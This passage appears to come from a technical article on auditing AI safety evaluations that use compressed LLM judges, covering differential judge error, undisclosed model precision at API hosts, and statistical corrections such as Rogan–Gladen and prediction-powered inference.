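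In the earlier example, the reference judge caught 95% of both chatbots' harmful replies, while the compressed judge caught 60% of chatbot A's and 90% of chatbot B's. Here β<sub>1</sub> is −0.05 and β<sub>3</sub> is −0.36, so the compressed judge lowers the odds of an "unsafe" verdict by about 5% for B and 34% for A.

Dubois and colleagues suggest using a *region of practical equivalence*, which works like the tolerance above, to decide whether an effect is too small to matter. They mention a commonly used region from −0.18 to 0.18 on this scale. That is too wide for many safety comparisons. At a reported rate of 9%, the rate could move anywhere between 7.6% and 10.6%, so a judge could pass while shifting the result by three quarters of the gap between A and B.

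The full method has two other features that suit an audit:

- Graders of the same type share information, so the model pulls an extreme estimate based on little data towards the group's average. The same technique would help with languages that have few replies.
- The method can estimate how well graders would agree if each one's overall harshness disappeared. If agreement then rises sharply, as it does in the paper's simulated data, most of the disagreement came from a consistent shift. If it hardly rises, the cause may be noise or harshness that varies between items.

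An effect such as β<sub>3</sub> can appear without differential error when the chatbots' rates of harm are very different. Suppose that compression lowers the judge's sensitivity from 0.95 to 0.75 for every chatbot, and that one chatbot is harmful half the time and another 1% of the time. The judge then flags the first chatbot much less often than before, but the second only slightly less often, because few of its responses are harmful. As a result, β<sub>3</sub> is −0.34 even though the judge's error rates are the same for both chatbots. Adding human labels to the regression lets the evaluator distinguish differential error from differences in the rate of harm.

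### Consistent judges that are wrong

It is tempting to skip the human labels if a compressed judge always gives the same answer. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, tested this with two judges on a local computer, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each one scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times over, and nine people scored the same answers. (Tiwari ran the judges with Ollama, whose default copies of both models are 4-bit, so they were probably quantized.)

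| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with the same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with human scores | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average error | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average excess over human scores | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

The more consistent judge was also less accurate. The human raters agreed closely (average correlation 0.967), so vague grading standards don't explain the result. The answers came from a very small model and covered general tasks, so the figures may not carry over to safety measurements.

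A judge can also be stable because it is insensitive to changes that matter. Chen and colleagues tested this by editing scientific claims, either changing only the wording or making the claim go further than its evidence. With the judges set to a similar level of stability, their verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of the wording changes but changed after only 31.9% of the edits that made a claim overreach. A safety evaluator could run a similar check by removing the dangerous detail from a harmful reply and seeing whether the verdict changes.

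### Undisclosed precision

An evaluator may be using a compressed judge without knowing it. Chen and colleagues reached their judges through a service that forwards each request to one of several hosts. These hosts can run the same model at different precisions under one name, and most don't disclose which. By default, the service also switches hosts without telling the user. Chen and colleagues therefore specified the host as well as the model, turned off switching, and recorded which host answered each request. If a different host answered, they discarded the verdict and asked again.

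Several research groups have tried to find out which model a host is running without access to the host's systems. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared samples of text from commercial hosts with samples from the weights that Meta had published for four Llama models. In the summer of 2024, 11 of 31 hosted versions produced a different distribution of text from the published weights. With about 10 samples per prompt, the test detected a range of deliberate changes with a median success rate of 77.4%, though it doesn't identify what changed.

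Quantization is one of the harder changes to detect. When *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) applied the same test to a quantized copy of a smaller model, it detected the copy less than 20% of the time, and usually about 5% of the time, which is no better than the false alarm rate. The test can also give a positive result because of ordinary differences between hosts' software, even when the model is the same. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes another method and tries it on a host that replaces only some of Gemma 2 9B's answers with those of a 4-bit copy.

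A much cheaper check is to ask the model for a single word. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked 165 models for things like a random number between 1 and 100, in four languages. Models have strong and distinctive favourites, and about 120 questions can test whether a model is the one it is claimed to be, with an error rate of about 11%. In 10 of 34 comparisons between two hosts of the same model, the answers differed as much as those of different models. But the error rate is for telling different models apart, and a 4-bit copy may keep most of the original's favourites.

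A host can also change its software or settings and still consider the model the same. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) argues that the model name reported in an evaluation then no longer identifies the system that was tested. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) and *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) study how to detect such changes, however small.

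A simpler precaution for a judge, which doesn't require identifying the cause, is to have it grade a fixed set of a few hundred replies, including many borderline ones, at the start and end of every evaluation. If more verdicts change than in an ordinary repeat run, the judge has changed in a way that matters.

### Correcting the rate

Once people have measured a judge's error rates, the evaluator can solve the formula for the observed rate to recover the true one:

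$$\hat\pi = \frac{p+\mathrm{Sp}-1}{\mathrm{Se}+\mathrm{Sp}-1}.$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Lee and colleagues recommend for AI judges. For the compressed judge with a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.98, the reported rates were 9.3% for A and 7.8% for B. The correction gives the true rates, which are (0.093 − 0.02)/0.73 = 10.0% for A and 8.0% for B.

In practice, the error rates are estimates, and their uncertainty carries over to the result. If people labelled *m*<sub>1</sub> harmful and *m*<sub>0</sub> harmless replies, and the judge graded *n* others, the variance of the corrected rate is roughly

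$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{\pi^2\,\mathrm{Se}(1-\mathrm{Se})}{m_1} + \frac{(1-\pi)^2\,\mathrm{Sp}(1-\mathrm{Sp})}{m_0}\right],$$

where *J* is Se + Sp − 1. With 1,000 graded replies, 100 labelled harmful ones and 400 labelled harmless ones, A's corrected rate is 10.0% ± 3.2 points. The raw rate had a margin of only ±1.8 points, but around a biased figure.

Because most replies are harmless, errors in estimated specificity matter more than errors in estimated sensitivity. With 500 labels, the best split for A would be about 130 harmful replies and 370 harmless ones. Lee and colleagues propose a way to adjust the split as labels come in, since nobody knows the error rates at the start.

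The correction requires a judge that does better than guessing, and it gives a negative rate whenever the reported rate is below the assumed false-alarm rate, as in the earlier Llama Guard 4 case. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead fits the rate by maximum likelihood, with limits on how high the judge's error rates can be.

### Why shared error rates can't fix a ranking

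The correction fails if the evaluator uses one pair of error rates for chatbots on which the judge behaves differently. In the example with a sensitivity of 0.60 on A's replies and 0.90 on B's, the pooled sensitivity is 0.73:

| | A | B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 10.0% | 8.0% | +2.0 |
| Reported rate | 7.8% | 9.0% | −1.2 |
| Corrected with pooled error rates | 8.1% | 9.9% | −1.7 |
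| Corrected with each chatbot's own error rates | 10.0% | 8.0% | +2.0 |

(The gaps come from unrounded rates.) The pooled correction makes the wrong ranking look stronger, and it always will, because with shared error rates the corrected gap is the reported gap divided by *J*. *J* is less than 1 for any imperfect judge, so the division widens the gap without changing its sign.

Fiedler found the same failure in real data, with Mistral Large judging Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on exam questions. These are the estimates of Gemma's lead in accuracy, in percentage points, with 95% intervals:

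| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| Prediction-powered inference | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, the shared correction changed the estimate from 12.7 points to 33 points, and both are wrong. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence, but the judge could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, so the interval became too wide to be useful.

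The mathematics result is more worrying because a reasonable check would not have revealed the problem. The judge's *J* was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference included zero. An evaluator might have concluded that it was safe to use the same correction for both models, but doing so showed Qwen confidently ahead when the two were practically tied.

Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and *J* for each model, with intervals, and making a weaker claim when these figures are poor. Choosing a correction because it gives the most convenient answer would defeat the purpose of correcting the bias.

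Correcting for a suspected preference can also remove real information. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, removing a judge's preference for length made it worse at finding the top two of seven answers in Nectar, a dataset whose reference rankings favoured longer answers. The share it found fell from 0.58 to 0.52.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, the last method in the table, starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to make them more precise. People label a random sample of a chatbot's replies, and the judge grades that sample and a much larger set. The estimate is

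$$\hat\pi = \bar{y}_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\left(\bar{j}_{\text{large}} - \bar{j}_{\text{labelled}}\right),$$

where *ȳ* is the share of the sample that people call harmful, and the two *j̄*'s are the shares that the judge flags in the large set and in the sample.

Suppose people find 9.6% of 500 replies harmful. The judge flags 9.0% of the same 500 and 9.3% of another 10,000. The 500 replies were evidently a little milder than the other 10,000, so with λ = 1 the estimate rises by the 0.3-point difference, from 9.6% to 9.9%. The judge's bias cancels because it affects both of its rates equally.

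A version called PPI++ chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge is poor, λ moves towards zero and the estimate approaches the one from human labels alone. The Rogan–Gladen correction has no such safeguard, because it divides by *J*, which shrinks as the judge gets worse. As Fiedler reports, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* found PPI++ more efficient than that correction for yes-or-no verdicts.

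The method needs separate labels for each chatbot, which protect it from differential error. Fiedler shows that if an evaluator reuses one chatbot's labels for another, λ must equal 1/*J* to remove the bias, which reduces the method to the Rogan–Gladen correction.

It isn't always accurate. In biology, it identified the right leader but overstated the lead by about 10 points. The estimate with the other judge, Gemma 4 31B, was too high by a similar amount, so the labelled questions may have favoured Gemma 3.

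Compressing the judge still has a cost here, which the evaluator pays in labels. For chatbot A, with 500 labels and 10,000 further replies graded by the judge, the figures are:

| Source of the estimate | 95% margin | Equivalent number of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±2.6 points | 500 |
| With the compressed judge (sensitivity 0.75) | ±1.8 points | 1,090 |
| With the reference judge (sensitivity 0.95) | ±1.3 points | 1,920 |

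An evaluator using the compressed judge would need about 900 labels instead of 500 to match the reference judge's precision. If the 400 extra labels cost more than running the larger judge, the compressed judge is more expensive overall.

### How many labels a judge can save

These savings are limited when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that, in this case, no method of removing the judge's bias can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. The savings in their experiments were even smaller.

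For harm, a chatbot's "accuracy" is the share of its replies that are harmless. The limit therefore applies when the judge makes at least as many errors as there are harmful replies. In the table, 10% of A's replies are harmful and the compressed judge errs on only 4.3% of A's replies, so it can save more than half of the labels.

The same judge saves far fewer labels when the chatbot is safer. If only 2% of replies are harmful, the judge misgrades about 2.5% of all replies, mostly through false alarms. Even if it graded unlimited replies, it would save about 31% of the labels.
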